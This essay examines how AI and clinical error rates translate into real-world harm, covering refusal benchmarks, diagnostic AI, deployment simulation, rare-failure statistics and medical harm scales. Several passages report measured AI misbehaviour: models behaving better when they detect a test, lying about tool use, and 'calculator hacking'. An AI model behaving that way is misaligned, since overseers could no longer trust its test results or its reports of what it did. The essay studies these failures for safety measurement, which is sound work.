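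The tester can check whether the test's error rates hold in deployment by collecting a modest number of real cases of each type, for instance by replaying real conversations, and comparing the two sets of rates. If they roughly agree, the tester can reweight the larger test. If they don't, the real sample is better evidence, even though it is smaller. Agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee agreement in another. Begg and McNeil (1988) list variation among patients, hospitals and the radiologists who read the images as reasons why results for a new scan may not carry over.

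### Refusal rates and real requests

Yu and colleagues apply the same multiplication to AI safety scores. They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests, and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. Multiplying the share of requests that a model does *not* refuse by how common such requests are gives an estimate of how often it goes along with one. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, per million queries:

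| Category | Refusal rate | Requests | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

The last two rows differ from the table in the paper's main text, which contains a mistake. That table lists violence with a refusal rate of 80.6% and a result equivalent to 11,500 per million, and sexual content with 84.8% and 1,200. Multiplying out the printed rows instead gives about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content. The appendix, which covers 20 models, shows that the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates as well as their results. The mistake matters because Yu and colleagues go on to use violence and extremism as their example of high exposure, when the corrected result for sexual content is almost ten times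 higher.

Their main point still holds after the correction. The share of requests that the model fails to refuse is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but the number of unrefused requests is about a thousand times as high, mostly because people ask for sexual content much more often.

Yu and colleagues also write that the calculation preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not of the total. Averaged equally over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests and the smaller Llama 3 model 83%, so Opus looks slightly safer. Weighted by WildChat's frequencies, Opus fails to refuse about 20,000 requests per million and Llama about 13,700, because Opus is more permissive about sexual content, which accounts for most of these requests. This seems more useful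 for choosing between models than the result Yu and colleagues emphasise.

It doesn't follow that Llama is safer. The calculation counts an unrefused erotic story and an unrefused request for help with an attack equally. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out severity and that WildChat is not a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. A million conversations are also too many to read by hand, so frequencies on this scale usually come from an automatic classifier, which has false positives of its own.

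The spectrum effect is a further problem, because requests with the same label in the benchmark and in WildChat may be quite different. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate clusters, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. If the benchmark contains mostly planning requests and real users mostly write role-play, multiplying the benchmark's refusal rate by the WildChat frequency gives a figure that describes neither population.

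The frequencies also depend on the model. People who get a refusal may rephrase and try again, or move to a system that complies. A permissive model could then have a worse case mix than WildChat's, and a strict model could have a milder one.

### An AI system that beats doctors on hard cases

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors discussing which question to ask or which test to order next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with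 the finding that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but it was 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case file, answers and makes up plausible results for tests the real patient never had. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same. This imitates a doctor's work much better than a multiple-choice exam does. In that version, MAI-DxO scored between 80% and 85.5% in its main configurations, and 21 physicians, who were not allowed to look anything up, averaged 20%. Physicians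 scored 36% in the newer study, which suggests that their score depends a good deal on the test conditions.

Neither the 83% nor the 80% estimates how the system would do in an ordinary clinic, and they can't be reweighted to give such an estimate. The biggest gap is that the journal cases include nobody who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, as they acknowledge. The emergency cases may have the same gap. *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), lists de-identified hospital records, in a form close to discharge summaries, as the other source of real cases. If the emergency cases come from those records, they probably leave out many people whom a doctor would quickly reassure and send home.

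Suppose 200 of a clinic's 10,000 patients (2%) have a serious illness, and assume that the system finds 83% of them, or 166. If it wrongly diagnoses a serious illness in 1% of the other 9,800 patients, it raises 98 false alarms, and 63% of its serious diagnoses are right. If the false alarm rate is 20% instead, it raises 1,960 false alarms, and 8% of its serious diagnoses are right. The published scores give no evidence about which false alarm rate is more likely.

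The tests it orders would add to the problem. Physicians in the 2025 experiment ordered about seven tests per case, which is reasonable for a patient whose illness is hard to diagnose. If each test has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, about 30% of healthy patients given seven tests would get at least one abnormal result.

The comparison with doctors also depends on cases that the study did not cover. Imagine a clinic in which 1% of patients resemble the journal cases, 9% resemble the emergency cases, and the other 90% have coughs, rashes and sore backs. The system's lead over the doctors on the first two groups adds 3.4 percentage points to its overall accuracy. If the doctors are more than 3.8 points better on the routine 90%, they are more accurate overall. The system could also do very well on routine cases, but doctors see these complaints every day and probably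 make few mistakes on them, so it has little room to do better than they do.

Doctors trailed by less on the more typical cases, at 33 points instead of 47. The gap was smaller still in a different study that used early information from real emergency cases. A language model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time in that study, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Is Starting to Beat Doctors at Making Correct Diagnoses*. The studies used different models and scoring, so this only hints that the models' lead shrinks as cases become more ordinary.

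Even a perfect adjustment for the clinic's case mix would not account for differences in how patients describe their symptoms. In Microsoft's simulation, the model that plays the patient answers questions about history and symptoms in clinical language. Real patients forget things, leave out embarrassing details and describe chest pain as indigestion. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. A study would tell us little about an ordinary clinic unless it included patients who turn out to have nothing wrong with them and counted how many the system wrongly diagnosed.

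## Measuring failure rates on real traffic

Reweighting a test by case type works only if the tester has found the right types and measured the error rate on each. A tester can instead draw a random sample of real use and count the failures in it. This sample reflects the deployment's case mix without reweighting, including kinds of request that no test designer thought of.

Measuring failure rates for a system that people already use mostly requires access to the logs and a way of grading them. An unreleased system has no logs, so OpenAI replays conversations that people had with its previous model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The company's summary is *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

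### Replaying old conversations

For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the steps were:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
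5. After release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare.

The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing facts and lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates cover only part of what the models do.

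The simulation takes a real conversation, in which the old model wrote the earlier replies, and ends after the candidate model's first reply. It therefore misses failures that develop over several of the candidate's turns, although preliminary experiments with more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, which was blind but came too late to inform the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

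OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5 times, which means that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
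| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simplest forecast assumes nothing will change and reuses GPT-5.2's rate. Its median error over all 20 categories is also about 1.5 times. The simulation was closer in 11 categories and the old rate in 9, and the registered statistical test gave no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall (p = 0.66). The simulation looked better in the April version of the analysis (p = 0.20), but only because that version gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

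The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in 8 of those 11 categories. This is a weak test, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. Nobody can make this comparison before release either, because the size of the change is still unknown.

The same reservation applies to the headline result on direction. The simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. All 13 cases were disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on these prompts, so they predicted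 no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, both methods got 7 of 9 right.

By far the worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in reality, so any remaining gap must come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from that environment, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

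Environments are hardest to simulate when a model works with files and software. For coding agents, the team used another language model to simulate the tools and gave it access to a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids.

A developer could also combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change the simulation predicts. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation has a fixed bias, which would largely cancel in that change. The paper lists simulated rates for both models in nine categories. In these, multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change predicts GPT-5.4's rate with a median error of about 1.25 times, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.4 for the old rate alone.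 This is weak evidence, because it covers only nine categories and was calculated after the results were known, but the calculation takes no extra work.

A forecast counts as accurate here if a grader flagged similar shares of replies before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies, both shares are half the true rate, and the forecast still counts as accurate.

### A version for outsiders

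Only OpenAI can replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar comparison with more models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But for six categories that often involve tools or long tasks, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the rest, though a few very large errors probably account for most of that average. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages,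 and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though predictions for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. An outside auditor could use WildChat to roughly identify which failures are common in chat, but a harm estimate based on these rates could easily be several times too high or too low.

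### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also help because models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when they detect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test items, it will misbehave in about 0.12% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1.9% of conversations in deployment, roughly 16 times the test rate. Reweighting can't correct this because the measured rate for every case type may be distorted.

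Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can be enough to change its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model, built for research on evaluation awareness, whose replies contain a certain marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. When the researchers added a line to its instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because this model was artificially built, the result shows that the effect can be strong but doesn't show how strong it is in ordinary models.

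To measure how well GPT-5.2 recognises evaluations, Williams and colleagues gave it complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real traffic or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of ordinary tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and found them in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming.

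On this evidence, the simulation avoids most of the distortion because the model reads what real users wrote. This may not always hold. GPT-5.2 judged each transcript separately and did not have to tell a real conversation from its replay, and a more capable model might notice the kind of mismatch that spoiled the calculator-hacking forecast.

### Failures too rare to count

A sample can't give a useful count of failures that are too rare to turn up in it. Suppose a system passes all n items of a test. If its true failure rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

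(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it when a side effect has not shown up in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For small pilot studies, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

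If a system fails none of the items on a 1,000-item test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which allows 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number could also be zero. The test only makes higher rates implausible, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), the rarer the harm, the less a clean result helps distinguish a model from one that is twice as safe. On AdvBench, a safety benchmark with 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model if the two models' harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Once the higher rate is below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts can't make a clean result twice as likely from the safer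 model.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, and test items often aren't. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* calculates the bound under three assumptions about how alike one child's reactions would be, from unrelated to identical, because many children had received the varnish several times. Suppose an AI test has 1,000 prompts made from 50 templates. If all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, the test effectively has 50 items, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure, and it doubles if the grader detects only half.

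OpenAI puts the floor of its simulation at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The samples of real traffic for the three earlier releases had about 200,000 conversations each. A failure that rare would appear once on average in a sample of this size, but 37% of such samples would contain none. In ten million uses, it would happen about 50 times.

Discovering a new kind of failure takes more data than counting a known one. For GPT-5.4, the registered plan was to detect any new kind of misalignment that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared ten times. The audit found no new kinds. The evidence that such an audit works is one retrospective success, the detection of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

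### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test normally records one answer per question, but language models choose their words partly at random, so each question has some probability of producing a bad answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

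In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. They estimate each query's probability p of producing the behaviour and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

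For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no failures would have some warning of these higher risks.

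When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 queries was to cause a failure, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query set sizes they tried, 72% were. The queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they defined failure as producing one exact sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The forecasts therefore cover a narrower outcome than giving useful help. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and an attacker has no reason to limit themselves to queries like those.

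Expected harm depends more on the total number of failures than on the worst query, because many queries that each have a tiny chance of failure can together produce more failures than one query with a large chance. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

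The method can fail badly on messier data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The paper explains that a test may lack a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 5,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain none 82% of the time. When that happens, the line through the top ten scores describes only the ordinary prompts.

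To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its risks follow the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. A model trained against a risk score could learn to score well without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

Other methods make rare failures more frequent, then correct the estimate to account for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. An answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's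 weights. They also found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one user's wording may be a poor guide to the probability for the next user's.

A third approach splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, and one in ten of those leads to a longer one, six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this idea in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 queries. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, and they warn against treating the results as deployment rates.

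*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for single words or word fragments from models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The best method depended on the penalty for underestimating. Someone screening for catastrophes might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but its results would inflate an estimate of expected harm.

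### From misbehaviour to injury

All these methods measure how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm results. A failure rate from real traffic replaces the case mix and the error rates in the formula for expected harm, but the formula still needs the catch rate and the harm per uncaught error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries to get expected "incidents". The count depends on whether incidents include only harmful replies, or also any failure to refuse, or even gibberish.

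In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders flagged 247 replies per 100,000 for concealing uncertainty and 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm. If people catch both kinds equally often, the self-harm replies do more total damage when the average uncaught one is more than 67 times as harmful as the average uncaught reply that conceals uncertainty. A difference that large seems likely, but confirming it would require records of what happened to the users afterwards.

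## How much harm an error does

In records of how mistakes by doctors, nurses and pharmacists affected patients, harm per error varies by orders of magnitude. By one estimate, more than half of missed strokes lead to death or permanent disability. Only about one medication error in 100 injures anyone.

### Missed diagnoses

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated how many Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because a doctor missed a dangerous disease or diagnosed it too late. For each disease, the calculation comes down to this:

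Serious harms per year = new cases × share missed or diagnosed late × share of those errors that do serious harm

This applies the formula for expected harm to a whole country's health care. It has no separate catch rate, because a disease that someone spots in time doesn't count as an error. "Serious" covers the top four levels of a scale that insurers use for malpractice claims, from the loss of an eye or a kidney up to death.

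Newman-Toker and colleagues did this for five vascular conditions, five infections and five cancers. The table gives some of their results. The last column is serious harms divided by errors.

| Disease | Cases a year | Missed or late | Serious harms | Harms per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 166,000 (17.5%) | 94,000 | 57% |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 19,000 (1.5%) | 10,000 | 53% |
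| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 134,000 (9.9%) | 79,000 | 59% |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 50,000 (22.5%) | 32,000 | 64% |
| Vascular events outside the top five | 3,173,000 | 372,000 (11.7%) | 46,000 | 12% |
| All vascular events, infections and cancers | 13,697,000 | 1,514,000 (11.1%) | 603,000 | 40% |

A missed heart attack is about as dangerous as a missed stroke, but doctors miss so few heart attacks that missed strokes do about nine times as much serious harm in total.

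The 15 diseases account for 403,000 serious harms a year, and the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers bring the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies suggest that these three groups cause 75.8% of all serious harm from diagnostic error. Dividing 603,000 by 0.758 gives 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year, of which about 371,000 are deaths. Newman-Toker and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible values, which gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

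Across the three groups, doctors miss or delay 11.1% of diagnoses, and 4.4% of patients suffer serious harm as a result, so about 40% of these errors cause serious harm.

### Where the 40% comes from

Most studies that count missed diagnoses don't record what happened to the patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues therefore took one figure for all diseases from five studies, in which 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. They adjusted it for each disease with a severity weight based on how often malpractice claims about that disease involve serious harm. The weight works out to about 1.8 for stroke and 0.4 for the less common vascular events. The difference between 57% and 12% in the table therefore comes from malpractice claims rather than from following two groups of patients.

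Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) examined the five studies in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal. Two of the studies asked physicians to recall an error, which pushes the rate up because people tend to remember the errors that ended badly. Two more reviewed medical records that contained warning signs of harm, which also pushes the rate up. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably gave too low a rate. The estimate also lacks a control group, or "comparator" in the terms used for AI systems, so it is unclear how many of the 374 patients would have died or become disabled even with a prompt diagnosis.

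The editorial also mentions the small number of harms, but that seems a lesser problem. The sampling error on 374 out of 1,216 (30.8%) is only about 2.6 percentage points either way. Bias in the 30.8% matters much more because the calculation applies that figure to every disease. If the true figure were half as large, the estimate of 795,000 would fall to about 400,000, far below the published range.

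Another objection concerns how many patients had the diseases. The main estimate includes vascular events and infections that hospitals listed as a patient's second diagnosis, and Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think that missing one of these usually does less harm. They prefer an alternative calculation that leaves them out and gives 549,000 serious harms. This also lowers the number of errors, from 2.59 million to 1.78 million, so harm per error is about 31% in both versions, almost exactly the figure used as an input.

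As a cross-check, Newman-Toker and colleagues added up separate estimates for hospitals, emergency departments and clinics. They got about 855,000 serious harms, but the range of 490,000 to 1,659,000 is too wide to confirm much. Emergency physicians also dispute one of the inputs, a review by the same team. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) objects that the review's overall error rate comes from three small studies totaling 1,758 patients. Emergency physicians have a stake in this, as does the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, which helped fund the 795,000 estimate and which Newman-Toker used to lead.

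A British estimate is far lower. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites an estimate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year in UK primary care, about 60% of them from diagnostic error. That is about 21 per 100,000, compared with roughly 250 per 100,000 people in the American estimate. The American estimate also covers hospitals and emergency departments and defines harm differently, but a twelvefold gap is still a reason for caution.

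### Medication errors

*Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*, a 1995 paper by David Bates and colleagues, covered 379 admissions to three medical units of a large hospital. Pharmacists reported errors, and nurses reviewed every patient's chart. The researchers found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders. Five errors injured a patient and another 35 could have, according to MDedge's *Digital Prescribing Reduces Errors on Many Levels*. About 1% of errors therefore caused an injury, although with only five injuries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%.

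Not all such injuries are severe. Another 1995 paper by Bates and colleagues, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, classed 43% of preventable drug injuries as serious and 20% as life-threatening, and none were fatal.

In *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error*, Elliott, Camacho, Faria and colleagues (2020) estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, of which 72% have little or no potential for harm and 2% have the potential for severe harm. They calculated the total by multiplying the error rate at each stage, from prescribing a drug to monitoring its effects, by the number of opportunities for error. Separately, they estimated that avoidable drug injuries cause or contribute to 1,708 deaths a year, which is one death for every 139,000 errors.

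Nobody had followed the errors through to their outcomes, so Elliott and colleagues estimated deaths from studies of hospital patients with drug injuries. They assumed that the "definitely avoidable" injuries were the ones that errors had caused. Including possibly avoidable injuries and making other broad assumptions gives 22,303 deaths, or one per 11,000 errors.

The stages with the most errors are not the ones with the most dangerous errors:

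| Stage | Share of all errors | Share of potentially severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Moving between hospital and home | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Dispensing | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Giving the drug | 54.4% | 7.3% |
| Monitoring | 7.0% | 56.3% |

To reduce its error count, a health service would start with the nurses and carers who give out the drugs, but to prevent severe harm it would probably start with monitoring, such as making sure that patients on risky drugs get their blood tests. The exact shares are uncertain because the severity figures for monitoring in general practice were also used for hospitals and care homes, which had no data of their own.

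The same is true of where errors happen. Elliott and colleagues' abstract puts 71% of errors in primary care, but in their results that figure is primary care's share of potentially harmful errors. Its share of all errors is 38%. Care homes have slightly more errors than primary care, but about 90% of them are minor.

### What counts as an error

On these estimates, there is one death for every seven missed dangerous diseases and one for every 139,000 medication errors, about a 20,000-fold difference.

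Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Newman-Toker and colleagues count a missed diagnosis only if the disease is dangerous, whereas Elliott and colleagues count every slip, including those that someone corrects before the patient takes the drug. Counting diagnostic errors of all kinds lowers the harm per error. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate, also by Newman-Toker's team, that 5.7% of visits to US emergency departments involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm from one. By that estimate, about 5% of errors cause such harm, instead of 40%.

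Applying a harm rate from another setting to an AI system can produce a badly wrong estimate. If a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers to health questions and nobody catches them, they would cause 400 deaths and permanent disabilities at a rate of 40% per error, but about 0.007 deaths at the English rate for medication errors. Most benchmarks mix trivial mistakes with dangerous ones, so neither rate applies until someone sorts the wrong answers by the harm they could cause.

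### Severity scales

The World Health Organization's classification for patient safety has five levels of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "None" means no symptoms and no treatment. Mild harm causes minor or short-lived symptoms that need little more than observation. Moderate harm requires further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or causes lasting loss of function. Severe harm requires a life-saving or major intervention, shortens the patient's life or causes major permanent disability.

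For medication errors, many hospitals use the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body. It runs from A to I:

- **A:** circumstances that could lead to an error
- **B:** an error that never reached the patient
- **C and D:** an error that reached the patient without harm, though in D staff had to monitor the patient or step in to make sure of that
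- **E and F:** temporary harm, which in F led to a hospital stay or prolonged one
- **G:** permanent harm
- **H:** harm that required an intervention to keep the patient alive
- **I:** death

The index combines two factors of the expected harm formula. The share of errors in category B gives a catch rate. Among errors in categories C to I, the share in E to I gives the probability that an uncaught error injures someone. The index does not give severity weights, and even the order of its categories is debatable, since a patient who is revived and recovers fully (H) may be better off than one who loses a leg (G).

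### Why multiplying ranks fails

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method that hospitals adopted from engineering, combines ranks of this kind into a single score. A team lists the ways a process could go wrong, ranks each from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ranks. The team deals with the highest scores first.

The three ranks resemble the factors in the expected harm formula, but multiplying them can put harms in the wrong order. Suppose a fatal overdose happens once in 10,000 prescriptions, and the team ranks it 10 for severity and 2 for occurrence. A mild rash happens once in 100 prescriptions, and the team ranks it 3 for severity and 7 for occurrence. Both get a 5 for detection. The overdose scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 and the rash scores 3 × 7 × 5 = 105, so the team deals with the rash first. But 10,000 prescriptions lead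 to one death and 100 mild rashes, and almost everyone would rather prevent the death.

Ranks record only an order, so a score calculated from them depends on how many levels the scale has and can't be a measure of harm. If the team added an eleventh level of severity and moved death up to it, the overdose would score 110 and come first, although nothing about the patients had changed.

Multiplication works when each number is proportional to the thing it measures. Probabilities meet this condition, and so do severity weights if an outcome with twice the weight is twice as bad. If each step on every scale means ten times as much, the ranks are logarithms, so the team should add them instead. Health economists' quality-adjusted life years are one attempt at a severity scale with steps of known size. The method is still useful for finding failures nobody had thought of, which doesn't require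 multiplication.

### How NOHARM rates AI advice

Wu and colleagues used the WHO's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm in NOHARM, their benchmark of AI medical advice. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians chose 149 that were detailed and clinically significant, and changed information such as ages and lab values to protect patients' privacy. Specialists reviewed the cases, and the final benchmark has ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, but every model did worse on the variants.

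To cover the advice that a system might give, Wu and colleagues had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Potential harm from getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Severe, moderate or mild if left out |
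| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None assigned |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe if done |

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving it more slowly, along with drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

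A language model compared each system's advice with the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This grading found the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but the grader often counted an omission when a system implied an action without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

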